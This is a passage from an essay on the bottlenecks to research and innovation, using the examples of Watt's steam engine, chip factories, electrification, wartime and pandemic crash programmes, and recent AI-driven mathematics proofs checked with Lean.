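| Period | Work on the engine | Main obstacle |
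|---|---|---|
| 1765 to 1768 | Small models | Watt needed paid work, which displaced the engine for over a year |
| 1768 to 1770 | Trial engine at Kinneil in Scotland | Leaks, poor workmanship and Watt's canal surveys |
| 1770 to May 1774 | Very little | His backer ran out of money, and Watt lived by surveying |
| May to November 1774 | Workmen in Birmingham get the Kinneil engine running | None that lasted |
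| November 1774 to May 1775 | A new iron cylinder replaces the old tin one | Uncertainty about the patent |
| June 1775 to 1776 | First engines for customers | Construction |

Lack of money caused the most delay. Watt's first major backer was John Roebuck, an industrialist whose coal mines kept flooding. Roebuck took on Watt's debts of almost £1,000 in return for two thirds of the invention. Tann dates Roebuck's bankruptcy to June 1770, whereas The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* dates his insolvency to the credit crisis of 1772. Counting the earlier interruption, money troubles account for about five of the eleven years by Tann's date, or about three by the later one.

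In 1773 Watt wrote that none of Roebuck's creditors valued the engine at a farthing. One of them, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, nevertheless took over Roebuck's share. In return, he cancelled a debt of £630 and promised £1,000 from future profits.

Boulton might have joined much earlier. Samuel Smiles's Victorian biography, *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, includes a letter from February 1769 in which Boulton predicted that the engine would need "money, very accurate workmanship, and extensive correspondence". But Roebuck had offered him the right to sell engines in only three counties, and Boulton wanted to supply the whole world. Better terms might have saved several years, although by October 1769 Boulton had committed nearly all his money elsewhere.

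### The leaking piston

Watt's design also needed more accurate metalwork than Newcomen's. A Newcomen engine sealed its piston with leather and a layer of water on top, but water would not stay liquid in Watt's cylinder, which was always hot. Watt tried pistons of leather, cork and asbestos, and sealed them with tallow, vegetable oil and horse dung. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) concludes that his real problem was the shape of the cylinder. The boring machines of the time tended to follow irregularities in the casting, and the blade's weight made it cut too much from the bottom.

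The ironmaster John Wilkinson bored cylinders accurately by mounting the blade on a rigid bar supported at both ends. In April 1776 Watt promised that a cylinder 72 inches across would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence.

But Watt's engine was working before he had one of Wilkinson's cylinders. In November 1774 he told his father that it did much better than any other engine yet made. This was the Kinneil engine, which Boulton's men had reassembled in Birmingham with its old tin cylinder. Smiles credits their skill. Much the same parts had failed in Scotland, so the improvement is good evidence that workmanship mattered, though Watt also had more time for the engine once Boulton was supporting him.

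Wilkinson's machine probably mattered more for selling engines than for showing that the idea worked. The tin cylinder was soon abandoned. One of the first commercial engines, at Bloomfield Colliery, had a cylinder 50 inches across, compared with 18 inches for the trial engine.

Better judgement could have saved time too. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* cites the historian F. M. Scherer, who argued that Watt could probably have used Newcomen's seal if he had been less of a perfectionist. The engine would have been less efficient than his final one but better than anything then on sale.

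### The patent and the wait for profits

Watt's patent dated from January 1769 and was due to last 14 years. By early 1775 six years had passed, and Boulton did not want to pay for tools and buildings unless he could count on a longer monopoly. Mine owners opposed an extension because they wanted to use the engine freely as soon as possible. Parliament took three months to decide, and in May 1775 it extended the patent to 1800. The experiments continued in the meantime, so the law delayed the engine by a few months at most.

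The patent may have done more harm by discouraging other engineers, and some historians blame Watt for holding back high-pressure steam. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, rejects this view, finding from new archival material that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license the technology. This weakens the case against the patent, but licence records can't show what other engineers decided not to try.

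Watt's engine did far more work with a bushel of coal than earlier engines. According to a history reproduced by IntraText, older engines around Newcastle could raise an average of a little over 5 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel in 1769. Watt's engines reached 21 million pounds in 1776 and 26 million by 1780.

Boulton and Watt had customers waiting but could not afford to build engines on credit. Buyers paid for the parts and labour, then gave the partners a third of the value of the coal saved each year, so income arrived slowly. Boulton sold an estate for £15,000 and borrowed from friends. In 1778 Watt doubted that anyone he had spoken to in Cornwall would lend even £500 against the engine business, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project. Smiles reports that the engine had still made no profit thirteen years after the original patent.

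Before 1774 the shortage of money kept Watt from finding out how to make the engine work, and after 1776 it limited how many mines could have one.

### Prices, craftsmen and useful knowledge

Historians disagree about why inventions like Watt's succeeded in Britain first. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with coal were worth developing there. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda emphasise skilled craftsmen and the apprenticeships that trained them. Mokyr also stresses "useful knowledge", meaning knowledge of nature that people could apply, and the culture that brought scholars and craftsmen together.

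Fuel prices influenced where engines sold. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that it paid mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Without those mines, there would have been no model Newcomen engine for Watt to repair. Watt's own engine saved coal, so it was worth most where coal was expensive. By 1780 Cornwall's metal mines had bought half of his first forty engines. One of these mines, Wheal Busy, saved about £2,400 a year and paid £700 of it to Boulton and Watt. If its engine cost £2,000, as Bloomfield Colliery's did, it would have paid for itself in little more than a year.

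But coal was also expensive in Cornwall before 1776, so its price explains why people wanted a better engine but not why they got one when they did. The history of the Kinneil engine supports Kelly and his co-authors on this point. John Smeaton, the leading engineer of the day, admired Watt's design but predicted that it would fail because too few workmen could build it.

Useful knowledge mattered most at the start. Watt found by experiment that steam could heat about six times its own weight of water to boiling point. The Glasgow professor Joseph Black then explained the result to Watt using his theory of latent heat, the heat a substance absorbs when it melts or boils without getting hotter. Watt also knew that water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, which explained why a hot cylinder reduced the old engine's power. Historians dispute how much Watt owed to Black, but he reached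 his solution through careful measurement as well as craft.

Watt's engine depended on all of these advantages, so it can't show which mattered most for Britain. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, compared Britain with France, using patents to trace how inventions in one field helped inventors in another. For example, if people who patented in metallurgy often went on to patent in steam engines, the researchers took this as a sign that knowledge flowed from metallurgy to steam engines.

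One test of whether these links mattered compared patenting in the ten years before and after major breakthroughs. Patenting rose in fields that usually drew on the breakthrough's field, but not in the fields it drew on. British inventors worked more in fields that helped many other fields, above all steam engines, while French inventors focused more on consumer goods such as shoes and lamps.

Rosenberger and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the gap in industrial growth between the two countries in the early nineteenth century. British industry grew by 3.1–3.5% a year and French industry by 1.9–2.5%, so half the gap is a little over half a percentage point. The French growth figures are disputed. The study also takes as given that British inventors worked in these fields, which wages, coal or training could explain. The study does suggest that skilled making can speed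 up invention as well as production. Wilkinson's boring method, which came from making cannon, is an example.

### The cost of a chip factory

Chipmaking shows how capital can become more important as design gets easier. Engineers once drew circuits by hand, but software now lays out billions of transistors and checks the design before manufacturing. Meanwhile, factories have become far more expensive. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

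The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In May 2020 it planned to spend $12 billion on a factory in Arizona. The plan grew to $40 billion for two factories by December 2022, and to $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre by March 2025. Because the plans also became more ambitious, the cost of any one factory rose less than these totals suggest. By 2024, one machine of the newest type for printing circuits cost more than $350 million.

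TSMC's total investment rose from about $17 billion in 2020 to about $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company planned to invest $52–56 billion that year. Its sales grew faster, from about $46 billion to about $122 billion between 2020 and 2025, so investment fell from 38% of sales to 33%. Capital had therefore not become a tighter limit for TSMC, though it had for potential competitors. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but by the mid-2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to do so on a large scale.

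Many other companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, design chips and pay a manufacturer to make them. They don't need to own a factory, but they still have to compete for production capacity in someone else's.

Money also can't buy a working factory at once. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, more than four years after the announcement. In 2023 the company blamed delays on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, a problem similar to Boulton's, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

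High factory costs limit research as well as production, because engineers have to test a new manufacturing process on the same kind of machines that will run it. Better simulation can reduce the number of trials, but someone still has to buy the machines. This may partly explain why keeping up with Moore's Law has taken so much more research spending.

### One motor in place of one steam engine

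Watt's customers saved coal as soon as they replaced an old pumping engine with a new one, but factory owners who replaced steam with electricity gained much less at first. The economic historian Paul David made their experience the standard example of a technology that brings its main benefits only after people reorganise around it.

Devine describes the change in detail in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or factory stopped.

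American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor connected to the same shafts, which kept nearly all the disadvantages of the old system. It couldn't save much money either. Fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even cutting the energy bill by a quarter would have reduced total costs by less than 1%.

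In the 1890s some factories began to use several motors, each driving a shaft for one group of machines. They could shut down one group while the others worked, and typically used 20–25% less coal. The larger change was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft. Overhead cranes could move materials, skylights could let in daylight, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 an engineering professor reported that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

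The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with both productivity measures set to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, then by 5.6% a year over the next decade. Motors supplied more than half of the power before this surge began. That fits David's account, because many of the earlier motors drove shafts and unit drive became common only after the First World War. But nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine worked out the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machines.

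Reorganisation can't easily explain the whole surge. By 1929 output per hour was about 50% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. Even if every factory had gained 30% from unit drive in that decade, much of the increase would still need another explanation. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright themselves caution against a purely technological account of the 1920s. The end of mass immigration, for example, had also made labour more expensive, giving employers another reason to use it carefully.

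### Why factories took forty years

Existing equipment was one reason for the delay. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing factories that were still serviceable was unprofitable. New factories could adopt electricity more easily, so the change depended partly on how quickly industries grew and old buildings wore out. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load.

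Part of the forty years also went to further invention, because some of the technology was missing. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. Nikola Tesla invented a simpler and cheaper motor in 1888, but its speed was hard to vary, which made it unsuitable for many machines.

The rest was largely a coordination problem. Factories needed machine tools with built-in motors, toolmakers needed customers for them, and power companies needed enough demand to justify large generators. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 power companies supplied 57%. Detroit Edison had encouraged this shift by lending motors to manufacturers and designing the installations for free.

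Faster thinking could have shortened some of this work. A good engineer could have drawn the ideal electric factory in 1895, and a few came close. But factory owners would still have had to pay for new buildings, and someone would still have had to persuade toolmakers to change their products.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making goods to planning a new factory layout, and output falls by 5%. Statisticians record a 5% fall in productivity, because they count the planners' hours but not the value of the plan. When the new layout later raises output, they record too large a gain, because they never counted the plan as an investment.

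Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the dip and rise in measured productivity. Sytsma (2025) explains in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that national accounts count a new factory as investment but treat much of the spending on retraining and new business processes as an ordinary cost. The J-curve offers a partial answer to the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher by the end of 2017. They inferred that investment partly from firms' stock-market values, so an overvalued market would make the estimate too high.

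It is less clear that electrification followed a J-curve. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose. But the fall had begun by the 1880s, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so something else must have caused at least the early part of it.

We also can't tell from a dip whether a recovery will follow. Sytsma compares the 2010s with the period since 2023, when generative AI came into wide use. The contribution of additional capital to growth in US output per hour rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. We would expect these figures early in a J-curve, but also if much of the investment never paid off.

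### Whether adoption has become faster

Steam took even longer than electricity to spread. Roots of Progress (2024) notes that factories did not widely use steam until more than fifty years after Newcomen's engine, and that steamships and locomotives took about a hundred. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after the engine. Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station.

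Much of this adoption lag was time spent on invention. Newcomen's engine moved up and down, which suited a pump but not a mill, and Watt did not patent his own way of producing rotary motion until 1781. His engines were also too heavy for a locomotive. An adoption lag therefore includes the time people needed to improve a technology as well as the time they took to accept it.

The broadest estimates come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner. The average lag was more than a century for steamships but about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones.

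Lags have therefore probably become shorter, but the comparison may exaggerate the change. Data that end in the early 2000s can't include a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1980, and countries that haven't adopted it yet are missing from the average. The mix of technologies has also changed. A person can start using a mobile phone without rebuilding anything, whereas a railway needs land, track and stations.

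A technology's arrival is also only the start of its adoption. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had moved closer to rich ones in how soon they first adopted technologies, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. American factories went through a similar stage between 1883 and the 1920s, when they had electric motors but had not yet changed how they worked.

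### Limits on discovery and limits on use

Research can move quickly even when adoption is slow. While most factories kept their drive shafts, electrical engineers developed better motors, generators and long-distance power lines. The forty years that factories took to electrify are therefore a poor guide to how quickly inventors could make progress. If machines had done all the inventors' thinking, discoveries might have come much faster while productivity statistics hardly changed for years.

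Some evidence suggests that recent growth has been limited in this way. Fort and colleagues found that firms' growth has slowed even though their research yields at least as many patents as before. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests possible causes, including political influence by large companies, slower spread of ideas from leading firms and slower growth in the number of workers. None of these would directly stop a laboratory from making a discovery, but nobody has yet shown how much of the slowdown each one explains.

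Slow adoption can still hold back research indirectly. Boulton and Watt needed income from pumping engines to support their later work, and engineers often discover a machine's faults only when customers use it. Long waits for sales also discourage research, as with drugs for early-stage cancers.

Laboratories also use new technology. A laboratory that buys faster analysis software but keeps the same staff, equipment and approval process is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor. To get the full benefit, it may need to move money to experiments, as in Jones's model, and change how it decides what to test. Until it does, the need to reorganise limits discovery as well as the use of discoveries.

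## Wartime and pandemic programmes that removed several limits at once

In a crisis, governments may provide almost unlimited money, shorten approvals and press rival organisations to cooperate, while scientists remain only as capable as before. This reverses the usual historical test, in which thinking becomes easier and everything else stays much the same. If money, approval and coordination were holding research back, it should speed up a great deal. The test is imperfect because governments also move more scientists onto the problem, which increases the amount of thinking even if it doesn't improve the quality.

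### Buying research in a hurry

In June 1940, before the United States had joined the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush's committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how it worked.

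The OSRD paid universities and companies to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but it didn't tell them how to do the work or demand a particular result. Contracts often ran for only six months, on the understanding that the OSRD would renew them if the work was going well. Officials could review a proposal within a week, and researchers usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Several companies refused to take part when the government wanted to decide who would own their inventions. The OSRD then let most companies keep their patents, as long as the military could use the inventions for free.

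The wartime radar programme moved quickly. In the autumn of 1940 a British delegation brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that made powerful short-wave radar possible. A new laboratory at MIT began work on 10 November, months before its contract was ready, and was testing radar sets from the university's roofs by January. It grew from about 20 scientists to more than 4,000 staff.

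### Five ways to make a bomb's fuel

The OSRD also ran the early research on the atomic bomb, before the army took it over as the Manhattan Project. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a weight difference of little more than 1%. The alternative was to put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb.

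By May 1942 researchers had five promising methods. Three separated uranium isotopes, using porous barriers, magnets or centrifuges. The other two made plutonium, in reactors that used graphite or heavy water to slow neutrons. Nobody could calculate which would work at factory scale. The project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead, so they proposed to build pilot plants for all five at once.

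If each method had a 40% chance of working and took two years to try, trying only one would leave a 60% chance of having nothing after two years. Trying all five at once would cut that chance to 8% (0.6⁵), provided the failures were independent. However, most of the money may go to methods nobody ends up needing.

The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges and heavy-water reactors in 1943. It also started building full-size plants before it had results from the pilot plants. A team in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

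Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945, which came to $1.89 billion.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium separation | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water and overheads | $167 million | 9% |

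Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost 21 times as much as Los Alamos, but the most expensive step isn't always the slowest. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the bomb they had planned, and they had to develop a much harder design. Better thinking could have shortened the design work, but the scientists could not have measured the problem much sooner because they needed plutonium samples from a reactor at Oak Ridge.

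Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, and the first atomic bomb test took place 45 months later. We can't say how long the same work would have taken in peacetime, but we can compare it with later programmes that started with much of the thinking already done. Soviet spies had obtained detailed plans from Los Alamos, and British scientists had worked there. The Soviet Union still took four years from the start of its all-out programme in 1945 to its first test, and Britain took almost six years from its decision in 1947. Both countries had fewer resources than the United States, but their timelines suggest that most of the delay remained even when a country knew how to build the bomb.

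### Penicillin between 1928 and 1945

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria in one of his dishes, and published the finding the next year. Mass production took another fifteen years, and the main obstacle changed several times.

| Period | Main obstacle | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1939 | Neglect, and a substance that was hard to extract | A team at Oxford takes up the problem and learns to purify penicillin |
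| 1939 to 1941 | Too little penicillin for proper trials | Howard Florey, who led the Oxford team, seeks help in the United States |
| 1941 to 1943 | The mould makes very little penicillin | A new way of feeding the mould, and better strains |
| 1943 to 1945 | Too few factories | Companies and the US government build them |

It is hard to tell how much of the ten-year delay in developing penicillin was due to neglect and how much to difficult chemistry. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that Fleming's paper attracted little notice, and that penicillin was unstable and hard to isolate, which made people doubt it could be a medicine. Neglect probably explains much of the delay, since a small team solved the purification problem soon after taking it up. But laboratory techniques had improved by then, so an earlier team might have found purification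 harder.

Florey's colleague Norman Heatley worked on the penicillin yield with scientists at a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, they greatly increased it by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making starch. Apart from Fleming's strain, only one of the 1,000 related strains in one expert's collection made any penicillin. The strain that companies eventually used came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a market and produced six times as much as Fleming's. Nobody could have predicted from theory where a better strain would be found, so people had to search for one.

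The United States also had an industry suited to making penicillin. Pfizer had been growing mould to make citric acid since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. *Alexander Fleming* reports that air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials held back production in Britain. British scientists had the same knowledge, so this is a good example of capital and manufacturing skill limiting production.

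American companies were reluctant to make penicillin at first, and some feared that the mould would contaminate their other products. The OSRD's medical committee gave them progress reports and helped them get permission to cooperate under competition law. The War Production Board contacted 175 possible producers and chose about 20. Private companies paid nearly three quarters of the $30 million spent on plants, while the government offered tax relief and bought most of the wartime output. Coordination and an assured buyer therefore mattered at least as much as public grants.

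Gross and Sampat report that companies made 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough to treat about 40 patients. By June 1944 they made enough for more than 100,000 patients a month, and a year later enough for about 650,000. The cost of treating one patient fell from about $200 to less than $10.

At the same time, the OSRD tried to make penicillin from ordinary chemicals instead of mould. Its medical leaders thought this would be cheaper and easier, and some scientists promised results within months. Nine companies, two universities and a government department took part, but the chemistry proved too difficult, and the OSRD closed the programme once fermentation had succeeded. The work helped later researchers develop new penicillins, but it may have done some harm during the war, because companies hesitated to build fermentation plants that synthetic penicillin might soon make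 worthless.

### A Covid-19 vaccine in eleven months

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) by GAO, the office that audits US government programmes for Congress. The previous record was four years (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). The table follows Moderna's vaccine. Its dates up to the first volunteer come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

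| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Scientists finish the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives it in Phase I | 65 |
| 29 May | Phase II begins | 139 |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna reports its main results and applies for authorisation | 324 |
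| 18 December | US regulator authorises emergency use | 342 |

The vaccine took 342 days, about four times as fast as the previous record and eleven times as fast as a ten-year programme. Design took two of those days, so instant design would have made almost no difference. Even if everything before the first injection had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only 1.2 times as fast.

But the design was quick because earlier researchers had already done the difficult part. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In this case the protein is the virus's "spike", which a person's cells make and which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA before, but researchers had spent years learning how to get it into cells inside tiny drops of fat. Others had studied related coronaviruses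 and learned how to keep the spike protein in the right shape. If we included those years, thinking and laboratory work would make up a much larger share of the total time, and the difference from a ten-year programme would look smaller.

Companies saved time mostly by overlapping stages. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how they combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies alongside human trials, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Every company still tested its vaccine's safety in a small group before starting a large trial.

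### Waiting for people to fall ill

A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. For its Covid-19 trial, Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and gave half of them a placebo. Each volunteer received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illness that began at least 14 days after the second dose, or six weeks after the first.

By late November, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. As the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

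1 − 11/185 = 94%.

These 196 cases accumulated in about four months. An autumn surge in infections sped this up, doubling the total from 95 in about two weeks.

The FDA decided on Moderna's application in 18 days, instead of its usual 10 to 12 months. But it still required proof from a large trial and wanted about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, so collecting the evidence could not speed up nearly as much as the review did.

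Researchers could have avoided the wait for natural infections by infecting volunteers on purpose. During the Second World War the OSRD paid for tests on prisoners and people in institutions that researchers could not run today. A modern trial would use consenting volunteers, but it would probably have to leave out older people, who were most at risk from Covid-19, and it would be too small to reveal rare side effects.

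### Who paid for the risk

A company normally finishes one stage of a trial before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to remove this reason for waiting. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, paid for trials and manufacturing, and ordered doses in advance. Pfizer paid for developing its own vaccine but had a large government order. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion.

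At the end of January 2021, two of the six vaccines had been authorised and one had not yet started Phase III. As with uranium, supporting rival methods made it much less likely that one failure would delay the whole programme.

This cost far less than waiting would have. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021, including a dollar value for lives lost. That is more than $20 billion a day, so ending the pandemic one day sooner would have been worth more than the whole $13 billion. Few research projects have such a large payoff, which helps explain why companies and governments don't usually run every stage at once.

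Mass supply still took time. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses the programme aimed for. GAO lists shortages of factories, materials and trained staff. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The US army's engineers oversaw factory expansions and the government sped up visas for foreign technicians, but new workers needed time to gain experience.

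Treatments received much less coordination than vaccines. Researchers started many trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, although trials were competing for a limited number of patients. During the war, the OSRD had decided which researchers would receive scarce penicillin and collected their results. The contrast suggests that money and urgency can lead to much duplicated work when nobody is responsible for preventing it.

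### The war on cancer and other disappointments

Money and political support did much less for cancer. In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, after campaigners had raised hopes of a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled by 1977, or more than doubled after inflation. But the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer rose by about 8% in the twenty years after the Act before it began to fall.

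Smoking caused much of the rise, so the death rate understates what the research achieved. Doctors became far better at treating childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, for example. No general cure appeared, partly because scientists didn't yet understand the disease. The programme spent heavily on a search for cancer viruses, which turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. In 1976 researchers showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells, which suggested that damage to patients' own genes could cause cancer. Trials that measured survival also took years. More money could pay for laboratory research and trials, but it couldn't produce the missing insight on demand or make survival results available sooner.

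The OSRD's search for malaria drugs also produced its best result, chloroquine, too late for soldiers to use in the war. The agency supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Chloroquine became an important treatment after the war, but wartime soldiers relied on atabrine, a prewar drug, once researchers had shown that it was safe and effective.

The famous successes are a biased sample, because politicians who want a crash programme tend to invoke the Manhattan Project and few remember the failed effort to synthesise penicillin. Leaders also chose problems that looked ready to solve. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and the OSRD mostly applied what scientists already knew. A fourfold speed-up for a vaccine whose design was nearly ready is a poor estimate of what the same money and urgency would do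 for an illness that nobody understands.

### Borrowed scientists and lasting clusters

Crash programmes also take people away from other research. By October 1941 the OSRD's work involved 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists, and advances in pure science largely stopped during the war. The effect was smaller during Covid-19, when new trials for other diseases fell by about 5%, according to a figure cited by Gross and Sampat. A country can run crash programmes on a few problems, but it can't give every field most of its best physicists. Automated thinking might ease this shortage, but projects would still compete for factories and patients.

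At the height of wartime secrecy, the government kept more than half of new patent applications secret in some important fields, and up to 90% in others. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that this discouraged some companies from inventing in those fields and made it harder for others to build on their work.

The places that received OSRD money nevertheless did well in the long run. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarises another study by the two economists, reports that patenting in the most heavily funded places and technologies surged during the war, fell back to its old level when the war ended, and then grew for decades. By 1970, US patenting in OSRD-supported technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France.

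Most of the growth came in counties that had already patented heavily in the same technologies, so the OSRD strengthened existing centres more than it created new ones. Gross and Sampat find early evidence that continuing federal research money doesn't explain the growth. They think skilled people and companies attracted others. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other parts of the country, as with towns that gained a telegraph or railway. The comparison with Britain and France is some evidence of a national gain. But the US military remained a major customer for radar and electronics after the war, which gave companies a reason to keep inventing whether or not they had learned much from wartime research.

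## What AI has changed in research so far

AI has recently made some kinds of thinking take much less time and effort, while running clinical trials and building factories take about as long as they used to. This is nearly the opposite of what the wartime and pandemic programmes did. If experiments and other steps besides thinking are the main limit, research should speed up first in fields where the whole research cycle runs on a computer. The results of 2025 and 2026 are an early test of that prediction.

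### Mathematics

Mathematicians can test a proof without a laboratory. DeBardeleben describes an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly changed a program and an automatic test scored each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The previous best method needed 49 and had not been improved in 56 years.

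By 2026, AI systems were writing whole proofs. The table draws on DeBardeleben, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), and Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Lean is a program that checks proofs.

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI's results | Checking |
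|---|---|---|
| February | Attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof | Needed expert reviewers |
| May | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart | Nine mathematicians published remarks on it |
| August | Solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade | Lean proofs of all ten |
| October | 722 manuscripts on open problems | Lean proofs of many |
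| November | Proof that multiplying large n×n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer | Lean proof of the exponent |

When OpenAI released the August results, it put the cost at less than $2,000 per solution. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The October collection gives a better idea of the success rate. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the resulting manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so even if every failure took as long as a success, each result would have taken only about 32 hours of machine time, including the failures.

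The degree–diameter problem provides a longer record for comparison. The problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. With three links per point and at most two steps between points, for example, the limit is 10 points, because a point has three neighbours and each of them can lead to two more. Most larger cases are unsolved, but a computer can easily check whether a proposed network obeys the rules.

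Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of maximum links per node and maximum steps between nodes. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records, across 80 of these combinations, between January and 7 October 2026. The table's log lists far fewer for earlier years, but he warns that the log is incomplete for that period and that the timing alone doesn't prove AI was responsible.

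Together, the number of proofs and the number of records are good evidence that mathematicians can now get answers to many open questions much faster, though neither number measures how important the results are.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language by a person or an AI system. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. OpenAI's agents could also use Lean while they worked, so they could correct mistakes before anyone saw the result. Without Lean, human reviewers would probably have become a bottleneck much sooner.

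But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a carelessly worded statement about division may be much easier to prove than the real problem. Someone who knows the subject still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments for the August results, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

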